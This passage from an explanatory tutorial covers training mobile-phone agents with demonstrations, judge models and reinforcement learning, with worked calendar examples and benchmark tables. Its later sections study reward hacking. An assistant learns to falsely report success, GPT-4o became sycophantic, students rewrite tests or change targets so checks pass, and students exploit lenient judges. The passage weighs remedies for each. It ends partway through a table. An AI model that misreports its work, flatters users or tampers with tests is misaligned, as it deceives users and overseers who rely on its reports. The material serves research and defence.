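4. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on several thousand such labels and their reasoning, along with some attempts that a program had graded.

The trained judge matched verified labels on 86% of 1,000 attempts. It can score new attempts without further calls to the commercial models.

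The judge's remaining errors do more harm when the student rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge is right 86% of the time on successes and failures alike. If the student succeeds on half its attempts, 14% of the rewarded attempts are really failures. If it succeeds on only 10% of its attempts, 59% of the rewarded attempts are failures. By making successes more common, a warm start therefore also makes an imperfect judge more useful.

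Judges often find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one. A reward model can learn from such choices by giving each answer a score r and predicting that the judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training reduces −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. If one message to the invitees scores 2 points higher than another, the model predicts that the judge will prefer the first 88% of the time.

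### Scoring the steps in between

A teacher can also read an attempt and identify the steps that decided its result. In *UI-Mate*, a teacher model first studies the successful attempts in a group and extracts their milestones, such as having the right event open, and merges different valid routes into one outline. It then labels the steps of every attempt as making progress, causing an error, recovering from one or adding nothing. The training program turns the labels into weights w_t and computes each step's advantage from the whole attempt's advantage A:

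A_t = A · (w_t / average w) · m_t · s

Here m_t is 1 for steps worth training on and 0 for the rest. The factor s reduces the blame when something outside the student's control, such as a frozen app, partly caused the failure.

Suppose a failed attempt at the meeting task has an advantage of −0.125 at each of its eight steps. (UI-Mate subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.) The student opened the wrong event at step 2 and missed the mistake when it checked the event at step 6. If the teacher's labels lead to weights of 3 and 2 for these steps and 0.5 for the other six, the average weight is 1. Step 2 then gets an advantage of −0.375 and step 6 gets −0.25. The other six steps did no harm, so they get zero.

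UI-Mate also corrects an imbalance that arises when every step counts equally in training. Failed attempts tend to be longer because they contain more trial and error. If one success takes 8 steps and seven failures take 12 each, subtracting the ordinary group mean gives the success a total push of +7 and the failures a total of −10.5. UI-Mate instead averages the rewards over all 92 steps, which lowers the mean from 0.125 to 0.087 and balances the totals at +7.3 and −7.3.

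The step scores made training faster but did not consistently improve the final agent. With both the scores and a sampler that chose more tasks from the agent's weak areas, the agent often reached the same performance in fewer than half as many updates. This would be expected if the labels mainly replace averaging over more attempts. The method doesn't help when every attempt in a group fails, because it needs at least one success to find the milestones. Token-level scores from a teacher are more useful in that case.

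### Working out a reward from demonstrations

When a developer has good demonstrations but can't state what makes them good, inverse reinforcement learning can be used to find a reward under which the teacher's behavior would be the best possible. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave early algorithms for this in 2000 and identified the central difficulty that many rewards fit the same behavior. A reward of zero for everything fits any teacher, since no policy can then do better than another. *Learning from demonstrations* (2023) describes one remedy, which is to choose the reward that gives the teacher the largest lead over worse policies.

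Pieter Abbeel and Ng turned this into a way of training a student in 2004. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable facts about an attempt. For the meeting task, a developer might choose three:

| Feature | Teacher's average | Student's average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right event moved | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Everyone is free in the new slot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
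| Everyone has a correct message | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The algorithm finds the weights that give the teacher the largest lead over the student. In this example, if the sizes of the weights can add up to at most 1, it puts all the weight on correct messages. The student practices with the resulting reward, the algorithm computes new averages and weights, and the process repeats until no choice of weights gives the teacher much of a lead. Researchers including Abbeel and Ng later used related methods to teach a model helicopter flips and rolls, for which a reward would be hard to write by hand.

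Choosing features is hard when the teacher's judgment is subtle. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced them with a classifier D that tries to tell the teacher's steps from the student's. If D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the teacher took action a in situation s, training has two opposing aims:

min over student, max over D: average of log D over the teacher's steps + average of log(1 − D) over the student's steps − λ · (student's entropy)

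The classifier learns to distinguish the teacher's behavior from the student's, while the student learns through reinforcement learning to act in ways the classifier labels as the teacher's. The student's reward for each step is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's estimated probability that the step came from the teacher. The entropy term keeps the student's behavior varied.

The best possible classifier gives each kind of step the value D = teacher's frequency / (teacher's frequency + student's frequency). Suppose looking up free times makes up 12% of the teacher's steps but only 4% of the student's. Then D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If changing the event without looking makes up 1% of the teacher's steps and 9% of the student's, D is 0.1 and the reward is 0.11. As the student improves, the frequencies converge, D approaches 0.5 everywhere and every step earns 0.69. (Since every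 step earns something, a student can also gain by adding steps. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) addresses biases of this kind.)

This method, called adversarial imitation, deals with compounding error differently from DAgger. The classifier compares how often the student and the teacher reach each situation, as well as what they do there. If the student keeps opening the wrong event, where the teacher never goes, it gets almost no reward for anything it does there and learns to avoid it. This requires the student to practice, but the teacher doesn't have to label any of these situations.

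### When many rewards fit the same behavior

The ambiguity that Ng and Russell found seems to undermine the whole approach. If a teacher always opens each invitee's calendar before choosing a meeting time, it may value finding a time when everyone is free, or it may value opening calendars. As long as both rewards lead to the same actions, we can't tell which one the teacher has, however many demonstrations we see.

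The developer doesn't have to know the true weights for the student to copy the teacher well. In Abbeel and Ng's method, if the student's average on every feature is within 0.05 of the teacher's, its total reward is also within 0.05 of the teacher's under any weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. This guarantee depends on having the right features. If the teacher also cares about the tone of the message and no feature measures it, the student may match every average and still write rudely.

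Adversarial imitation rests on a similar result, which *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) restates. In a fixed environment, only one policy produces a given pattern of situations and actions. A student that matches the teacher's pattern exactly therefore acts as the teacher does in every situation the teacher reaches, whatever the teacher's goals. Once the match is exact, the classifier's reward is the same for every step, so it carries no information about those goals. For this reason, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't count the method as full inverse reinforcement learning.

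The objection still applies when a developer reuses an inferred reward after something has changed. Suppose an update to the calendar app adds a screen that shows everyone's availability at once. A student trained on a reward for finding free slots will learn to use the new screen, while one trained on a reward for opening calendars will keep opening them one by one. The objection also applies when the student is meant to surpass its teacher, because the two rewards then favor different behavior. An inferred reward describes what the teacher did more reliably than it predicts what the teacher would want in a new situation.

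### Inferred rewards for language models

GAD and PRISM apply adversarial imitation to language models. They reward the student for answers that a judge classifies as the teacher's. The judge can use any difference between the student's and teacher's answers, including length or a recurring phrase, so some of the reward may be for matching the teacher's style.

Learning from comparisons is a more common way to infer a reward. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked better. They fitted a reward model to the answers, then used reinforcement learning to train for high scores from that model. Developers now train language models in much the same way, often with a strong model making the choices. Comparisons don't fully determine the reward, because adding 5 points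 to the score of every answer to a request changes none of them. This doesn't affect training with GRPO, which removes the extra points when it subtracts the group's mean score.

Developers who can read the teacher's token probabilities may not need to search for a reward. If the teacher is the best policy for some reward minus a KL penalty, then that reward, apart from a constant for each request, must be proportional to log(π_teacher / π_ref), which Yang and colleagues scaled up.

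### MobileRL: demonstrations, reasoning, then practice

Xu and colleagues published one of the clearest accounts of the combined effect of these stages on phone assistants. They trained two open models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, to operate Android apps from a screenshot and a list of the elements on the screen.

In the first stage, the models copied about 97,900 demonstrated steps, most of them from human annotators. These recordings contained actions but no reasoning, so for the second stage a general-purpose model generated several lines of reasoning for each step, each ending in an action. Xu and colleagues kept those whose action matched the human's and trained the student on them. They then had the student generate more reasoning and trained it on the best examples. This stage used about 23,600 steps.

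In the third stage, the students practiced on hundreds of virtual phones with GRPO, making 16 attempts per task and earning a reward only at the end. Xu and colleagues made three changes to suit tasks of very uneven difficulty:

- **Shorter successes earn more.** With their settings, a success earns T_min / T, where T is its number of steps and T_min is that of the shortest success at the same task. If the shortest takes 8 steps, a success in 12 earns 0.67. Failures still earn 0, so giving up early doesn't pay.
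- **Good attempts return.** The program stores the attempts with the highest advantages, which tend to be rare successes at hard tasks, and trains on them again.
- **Hopeless tasks drop out.** If every attempt at a task fails in two consecutive passes through the data, the task comes up less often for three passes, after which the program removes it.

The success rates after each stage, in percent, were:

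| Stage | 7B, AndroidWorld | 7B, AndroidLab | 9B, AndroidWorld | 9B, AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 10.1 | 7.7 | 10.1 |
| Demonstrations without reasoning | 50.2 (+22.6) | 36.9 (+26.8) | 48.1 (+40.4) | 42.7 (+32.6) |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 56.8 (+6.6) | 38.7 (+1.8) | 66.2 (+18.1) | 45.0 (+2.3) |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.0 (+15.2) | 42.5 (+3.8) | 80.2 (+14.0) | 53.6 (+8.6) |

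The plain demonstrations made the largest difference in every column. Reinforcement learning was applied last, after the easier gains had been made, and still removed 35% of the 7-billion-parameter model's remaining failures on AndroidWorld and 41% of the larger model's.

In one test task, which resembles the meeting example, the agent had to create a weekly one-hour event at 14:00 called "Review session for Budget Planning". After the first stage, it set the end time to 16:00 and made needless checks. After the second, it skipped an adjustment and again got the length wrong. The final agent completed the task without wasted steps.

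Nearly all of the benefit of practice depended on the changes to GRPO. In a separate comparison on AndroidWorld, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.1% with all three changes, 63.6% without the stored attempts, and 64.8% without the removal of hopeless tasks. When Xu and colleagues removed both the stored attempts and the bonus for short successes, training collapsed after about 30 updates and the model finished at 58.5%, less than 2 points above copying alone.

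The AndroidWorld figures probably overstate how much practice would help with unfamiliar tasks. Xu and colleagues made their practice tasks by changing the inputs and starting states of AndroidWorld tasks, and removed only those that exactly matched a test task. The larger model's 8.6-point gain on AndroidLab is better evidence of general skill, because its reinforcement learning used no AndroidLab tasks. On a third test, which compares the agent's actions with recorded ones, both models did slightly worse after reinforcement learning. The larger one fell from 77.5% to 73.9% on requests that state only the overall goal.

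### A 2026 comparison with less to gain from practice

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMobile-2*, followed a similar plan with newer models and found that practice added much less. Their teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced about 11,600 successful demonstrations across more than 110 real and simulated apps. The students copied these, then practiced with group comparison on 512 simulated tasks, making eight attempts at each. Success rates in percent before training, after copying and after practice were:

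| Test | 9B student | 27B student |
|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 54.3 → 73.3 → 74.0 | 67.1 → 80.8 → 79.9 |
| MobileWorld, without tools | 12.8 → 39.3 → 38.5 | 35.9 → 48.7 → 50.4 |
| MobileGym | 9.4 → 35.9 → 38.3 | 37.1 → 48.4 → 51.2 |
| SPA-Bench, on physical phones | 25.5 → 48.9 → 48.9 | 31.9 → 57.4 → 59.6 |

Copying raised every score by 11 points or more. Because the demonstrations included only the teacher's successes, both students surpassed the teacher's 70.7% on AndroidWorld. Practice added at most 2.8 points, and its effects on AndroidWorld were well within the roughly 3-point variation between runs. The largest gains from practice were on MobileGym, which shares a simulator with the practice tasks and which Yan and colleagues also used to monitor training.

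Yan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when practice resembles the test, which would also explain much of the difference from MobileRL. Their students never practiced on AndroidWorld's tasks and had less left to learn after imitation. The researchers also trained only an adapter during reinforcement learning.

With their reward, the student can learn something even from failed attempts. A success earns 1 point, or 2 if the student used any of the functions that apps offer to agents directly, and very long attempts earn less. The student loses 0.2 points for each badly formatted step and another 0.2 for claiming success when the check fails. Eight failed attempts can therefore have different rewards. If half of them admit failure and half claim success, those that admit failure have an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the student can learn to report accurately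 before it can do the task.

A meeting assistant's setting is closer to MobileRL's, because the assistant will work with a known calendar and mail app. The developer can vary the names, dates and conflicts in a simulated calendar, and a program can check each result. The student can then practice the same kind of task it will face on users' phones.

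## What happens when the reward measures the wrong thing?

A reward is misspecified when what it measures differs from what the designers want. If training then leads the student to score well without doing what the designers want, the result is reward hacking. Any reward can be misspecified, whether it comes from a program, a judge model, users' ratings or the teacher's probabilities. A student trained by imitation usually reproduces a flaw about as often as it appears in the demonstrations, but reinforcement learning can turn a rare flaw into the student's usual behavior if the flaw scores well.

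### A false report that scores too well

Suppose a judge model grades the meeting assistant by reading only its closing message to the user. Before reinforcement learning, the assistant's attempts end in one of three ways:

- In 60% it finishes the task. The message often mentions a complication, such as an invitee who can't come, and earns 0.8.
- In 5% it falsely reports success. The message has no complications to mention and earns 1.0.
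- In 35% it admits failure and earns 0.2.

Training then maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives the formula for the best policy under this objective:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

At β = 0.5, the three factors are 4.95, 7.39 and 1.49. Multiplying them by the old probabilities gives 2.97, 0.37 and 0.52, and dividing each by their total gives the new probabilities. Other values of β give:

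| β | Finishes | Falsely reports success | Admits failure | Average measured reward | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 5.0% | 35.0% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 76.9% | 9.6% | 13.5% | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 0.26 | 80.8% | 14.5% | 4.7% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 61.8% | 38.1% | 0.1% | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 82.0% | 0.0% | 0.96 | 2.08 |

At first, training on the flawed reward helps the assistant finish more tasks, because finishing scores much better than admitting failure. Its success rate peaks at about 81%, then falls to 18% as false reports become common. The measured reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number sees steady improvement.

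β controls how far the student moves from where it started, but it doesn't change which outcomes get higher rewards. The ratio of false reports to finished tasks is (0.05 / 0.6) × exp(0.2 / β). The exponential is greater than 1 for every β, so any training on this reward makes false reports more common relative to finished tasks. If the judge also read the calendar and gave false reports a reward of 0, the assistant would finish more than 99.99% of attempts at β = 0.05.

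The averages also hide differences between requests. Some requests are impossible, for instance because the user has no permission to edit the event, so the assistant can only admit failure or lie. If it starts with the same 5-to-35 ratio of lies to admissions, it lies 12.5% of the time before training and 41% afterwards, even at β = 0.5.

### Over-optimization

Sometimes the measured reward keeps rising after the real result has begun to fall, which researchers call over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues used most of these comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized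 for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

They tried reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

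Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held at 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A student with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but over-optimized by about the same amount. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train directly on preferences, so removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent over-optimization.

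More recent work relates the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true quality grows roughly as:

√( min( log M, K ) )

Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. The proposed explanation is that training resembles picking the best of many random draws, where each extra draw adds less. Raising M from 1,000 to 1 million doubles log M but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Raising K far above log M brings no further gain and risks over-optimization.

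### Users' approval as a reward

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

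Several rounds of testing failed to stop the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It usually judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial shared a weakness with the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let behavior problems block a launch.

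This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings. The problem may have come from several changes combined, each of which had looked good individually. Still, the mechanism is plausible and applies to a phone assistant too. If the assistant wrongly reports that everyone knows a meeting's new time, the user may well press thumbs-up days before a colleague misses the meeting.

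A flawed reward can also affect later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblin metaphors to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward tended to favor answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over answers to the same problem that didn't. The metaphors then spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI also found many such words in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5 and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training demonstrations.

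### How a few bad demonstrations spread

Demonstrations give reinforcement learning some successes to build on, but they can also teach the student how to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic puzzle in which the student has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. The student can edit two files, one containing the puzzle and its answer and the other containing the test. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes, so the student can earn it by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test so that it always passes, or changing the target to a number it can reach. Khalifa and colleagues also checked each answer against the original puzzle, but did not use this true reward in training.

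The teacher, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 attempts and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers followed common practice and kept all 15,599 attempts that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were cheats that the filter couldn't remove because it relied on the same test the teacher had tampered with. The students copied the kept attempts, then practiced on new puzzles with GRPO, making eight attempts at each.

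When the researchers skipped the demonstrations, only two of eight models learned to cheat. After copying the demonstrations, the students still almost never cheated, but that changed within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Three of the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to cheat, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, cheated in over 96% of attempts in the final evaluation. They also solved fewer puzzles honestly than they had earlier in training. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, almost never cheated at any point in training. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may explain this, but did not test it.

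Comparing attempts within a group may explain why so few examples had such an effect. If a student cheats in 1.2% of its attempts, about 9% of groups of eight contain at least one cheat. When the other seven attempts fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65. A student that has learned to cheat on puzzles it can't solve will tend to cheat in groups where its honest attempts all fail.

Smaller models needed a higher share of bad examples before they cheated often. After training on the original demonstrations, Llama-3.2-3B, which is about the size of the meeting assistant, cheated less than 20% of the time. Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 demonstrations in which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. With any of these sets, the same model ended up cheating about 80% of the time. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than the original data, so the share seems to matter more than the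 number, although the amount of training also differed between the two experiments. Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 19% of the time with the 5% set and about 50% with the other two.

The demonstrations may also have influenced how the students cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had copied the teacher, almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target instead.

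The behavior carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, a monitoring model flagged solutions that just returned the answers to the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the flagged share rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These figures are approximate because the monitor's agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

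A phone assistant trained first on demonstrations and then by reinforcement learning faces the same risk if the developer uses one check both to filter the demonstrations and to reward the assistant's attempts. Suppose the task is to move a budget meeting from Thursday to Friday, and the check only tests whether there is a budget meeting on Friday. The filter would keep a demonstration that created a second meeting and left Thursday's in place, and the reward would then favor attempts that did the same.

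### Errors that do little harm

Some reward errors matter much less than others, and a few even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted them by their effect on training. Applied to the meeting task, their categories look like this:

| Error | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad result scores higher than the best one | Harmful, because training comes to favor it | A false report earns 1.0 and a finished task 0.8 |
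| A bad but common result gets a middling score | Harmful, because learning can stall there | Moving the wrong meeting earns 0.5 |
| A bad result scores too high, but below the student's current average | Little | Admitting failure earns 0.2 instead of 0, while the average is 0.6 |
| A result the student almost never produces gets the wrong score | Little | A very rare kind of message earns too much |
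| A middling but common result scores too low | Can speed up learning | Moving the meeting but telling nobody earns 0 instead of 0.5 |

The last case follows from how strongly training pushes the student toward each result. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, that push is the result's probability times its advantage, which here means its reward minus the average reward. Suppose the student half-finishes the task in 40% of attempts by moving the meeting without telling anyone, completes it in 2%, and fails in the rest. If half-finished attempts earn 0.5, complete ones earn 1, and failures earn 0, the average reward is 0.22. The push toward half-finished attempts is then 0.4 × 0.28 = 0.112, about seven times the push toward complete ones, which is 0.02 × 0.78 = 0.016. If half-finished attempts earn 0 instead, the push toward them is slightly negative and the push toward complete ones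 rises to about 0.020. Shang and colleagues prove that when complete success is rare enough at the start, partial credit can delay learning for an arbitrarily long time.

The experiments also included a real model with 1.7 billion parameters, which had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success taught it both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards worked well. In other cases, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so developers have to test which works for their task.

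The fourth row of the table depends on how long training lasts. In Shang and colleagues' proof, the error is harmless only if the result's probability at the start of training is extremely small, and the highest safe probability shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. In Countdown-Code, cheats made up about 1% of the demonstrations, which was evidently too many to be harmless.

This makes it hard to choose a reward model by its accuracy alone. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Counting only errors likely to do harm usually better predicted which reward model would work best, but the correlation with the true improvement stayed below 0.4.

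### Checking the result instead of the message

The most direct way to catch a false report is to check the calendar. Shi, Wu and colleagues built a judge that does something similar for desktop software (*Interactive Reward Agent*, 2026). It lists the conditions that a finished task should meet, then checks each one by reading files, settings and application data. On 321 recorded attempts, GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% correctly from the first and last screenshots and 86.9% with this method. The method used a median of 14,900 tokens per attempt, compared with about 3,000 when judging from the screenshots alone.

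The new method improved on earlier screenshot judges mostly by recognizing more real successes. The best of those judges wrongly passed 9 of 150 failures, and the new method 8 of 169. Wrongly passed failures are the more dangerous error for reward hacking. However, when Shi and colleagues used the method as a reward, with a smaller judge model, the trained agent completed 34.0% of tasks, compared with 34.9% for an agent trained with hand-written checks. This is encouraging because an agent that had learned to fool the judge would probably have scored much lower.

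*VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide what to check and when to stop. The judge was trained only on desktop tasks, but on unfamiliar mobile and web tasks it gave the correct verdict more often than the other judges tested.

An automatic check can itself be wrong. *UI-Mate* requires each check to fail on the starting state and pass on a correct final state. This rules out some mistakes, but a check that only confirms that Thursday is free of budget meetings would meet both conditions and still reward deleting the meeting. UI-Mate therefore has a second stage that tests whether each check matches the instruction. For the meeting task, the developer should also run the check on wrong results, such as a deleted event, a duplicate or a message to the wrong people.

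### Using several judges

A single judge may be too easy or too hard to satisfy. *NOVER* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter student model on general reasoning questions, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge. With lenient instructions, the student learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8%. With strict instructions, rewards were so rare that training was unstable and accuracy reached only 21.6%. With a model trained specifically as a judge, the student reached 30.0%, but it sometimes wrote only the first steps of a calculation and got credit because the judge finished the rest.

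Combining judges helps most when they make different mistakes. If two judges each pass 10% of failures and their errors are independent, both will pass only 1%. If both read only the closing message, the same confident lie may fool them both. One judge should therefore check the calendar and outbox while another reads the message for tone and clarity. Requiring both to approve also rejects more successes. If each judge independently recognizes 80% of successes, both will approve only 64%. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimization, but those studies don't show how well the approach works for phone tasks.

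### Keeping one measure out of training

Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimization because they had a gold score that was not used in training. A developer can do the same by having people inspect a random sample of finished attempts, including the calendar and the messages sent, and choosing the version of the student that does best in those inspections. In the worked example, the developer would then choose a β of about 0.26, rather than the smallest β available, which would score highest on the training reward.

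The held-out measure must assess models differently from the reward, because grading new requests with the same judge would repeat that judge's mistakes. OpenAI's trial with users had a similar problem, since it relied partly on the kind of approval that the update had rewarded. Repeatedly choosing models by one held-out measure also gradually makes it a target, so the developer needs to renew it.

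### Limiting how far the student moves

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a KL penalty keeps the student close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. The evidence that this helps is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model and acted like stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

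Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a much larger benefit when the reward was easy to exploit. They trained two small models on school mathematics, using either an exact check of the answer or a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. The models' accuracy, in percent, was:

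| Training | 0.5B, exact check | 1.5B, exact check | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No limit | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, the students learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger student lost nearly all its ability. The penalty prevented that collapse, but when the reward came from the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller student's score by 8 points. This helps explain why some recent developers have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards.

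Gradient regularization did best in every column. It steers the student away from weights where a small change would sharply alter the reward. The theory is that many hacks depend on narrow quirks of the judge. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it may not help when the reward is wrong over a broad range of answers. The false reports in the worked example are probably such a case, because almost any confident message would earn a high score.

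A KL penalty can also fail completely if the reward occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the student writes a certain phrase once in a million attempts, and the judge mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. Raising the phrase's probability to 1% adds about 100 to the average reward but only 0.08 to the KL divergence, and the other 99% of attempts don't have to improve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such "heavy-tailed" errors allow a policy to earn unlimited reward without being any more useful than the starting model. The reward models they tested did not appear to have such errors. A developer can rule them out by capping the reward, for example by using a score between 0 and 1.

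### Cleaning the demonstrations and penalizing cheats

Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model most prone to cheating in their study. All of them kept cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest work varied widely. Removing every cheat from the demonstrations before training worked best. Cheating stayed near zero during reinforcement learning, and the student solved about 78% of the puzzles.

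Reducing the reward for cheating also let the student keep improving at the puzzles. With the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25 points, an honest solution 1 point, and a failure 0. Increasing the penalty reduced cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Instructions not to tamper with the test worked less well. With a mild version, the student solved about 40% of the puzzles, and with a stricter one it solved none.

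Cleaning the demonstrations requires a reliable check of every example, but only once. A penalty requires a check during training, but that check only has to detect cheating, not recognize a correct answer. In the puzzle, comparing the files before and after an attempt was enough. For the meeting assistant, a program could compare each claim in the closing message with the calendar and outbox, and take away the reward for any false claim.

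## What happens when the teacher is a poor guide?

A teacher's demonstrations and probabilities, like a reward, can be an imperfect proxy for the behavior the designers want. A student can therefore get closer to the teacher while getting further from that behavior. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call this teacher hacking in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*.

Suppose a user with two budget meetings on Thursday asks an assistant to move one. A good assistant would ask which one in 90% of such cases, since the request makes it clear in the rest. The student asks 80% of the time and the teacher only 60%. Training the student to match the teacher reduces the KL divergence from teacher to student from 0.10 to zero, but it raises the divergence from the good assistant to the student from 0.04 to 0.23. The student in this example started out better than its teacher,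 but the teacher is usually better, which makes teacher hacking harder to foresee.

### An experiment with a known truth

Developers can't normally measure how far a student is from ideal behavior, so Tiapkin and colleagues let a model define it. They treated the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model, the "oracle", as correct by definition. Their main experiment, on summarizing news articles, had three steps:

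1. The oracle answered 25,000 prompts, and both the teacher (800 million parameters) and the student (250 million) trained on its answers.
2. The teacher answered 200,000 prompts, and the student trained for 50 passes to match the teacher's token probabilities on those answers.
3. On prompts held out from training, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle.

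The student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle shrank at first and then grew. Ordinary overfitting doesn't describe this well, because an overfitted student would stop getting closer to its teacher on new prompts.

The problem disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every pass. With fixed answers, it didn't arise in the first one to three passes. More varied data also helped. When the researchers used a fifth of the prompts with five answers each, the training loss and the distance from the teacher hardly changed, but the student ended up further from the oracle. Collecting two or three answers to every prompt brought the student closer to both the teacher and the oracle.

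The fresh answers came from the same imperfect teacher, so reusing a limited sample of its answers must cause part of the damage. But fresh answers don't correct the teacher's mistakes, and a student that matched the teacher perfectly would make all of them.

A developer without an oracle can still look for a warning sign in the student's distance from the teacher on held-out prompts. With fresh answers, this distance fell along a straight line on a log-log plot, but with fixed answers it left that line at about the time the student began to move away from the oracle. He and colleagues trained their phone agents on each demonstration three times, which is within the range that did no harm in these experiments, but the experiments used small, older models to summarize news, which is a very different task.

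### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that a student can achieve a low reverse KL, the divergence used in on-policy distillation, with very bad answers. Thinking Machines had called this measure "unhackable" in October 2025, in the sense that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behavior.

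They compared two teacher-student pairs on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In the successful pair, both models had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher was a copy of the student that had gone through reinforcement learning. In the other, a 4-billion-parameter teacher scored a 1.7-billion-parameter student that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. The figures are percentages:

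| | Correct | Reached the length limit | Badly repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teacher | 39.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B student, before | 20.9 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B student, after | 37.1 | 16.5 | 0.0 |
| 4B teacher | 19.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 1.7B student, before | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
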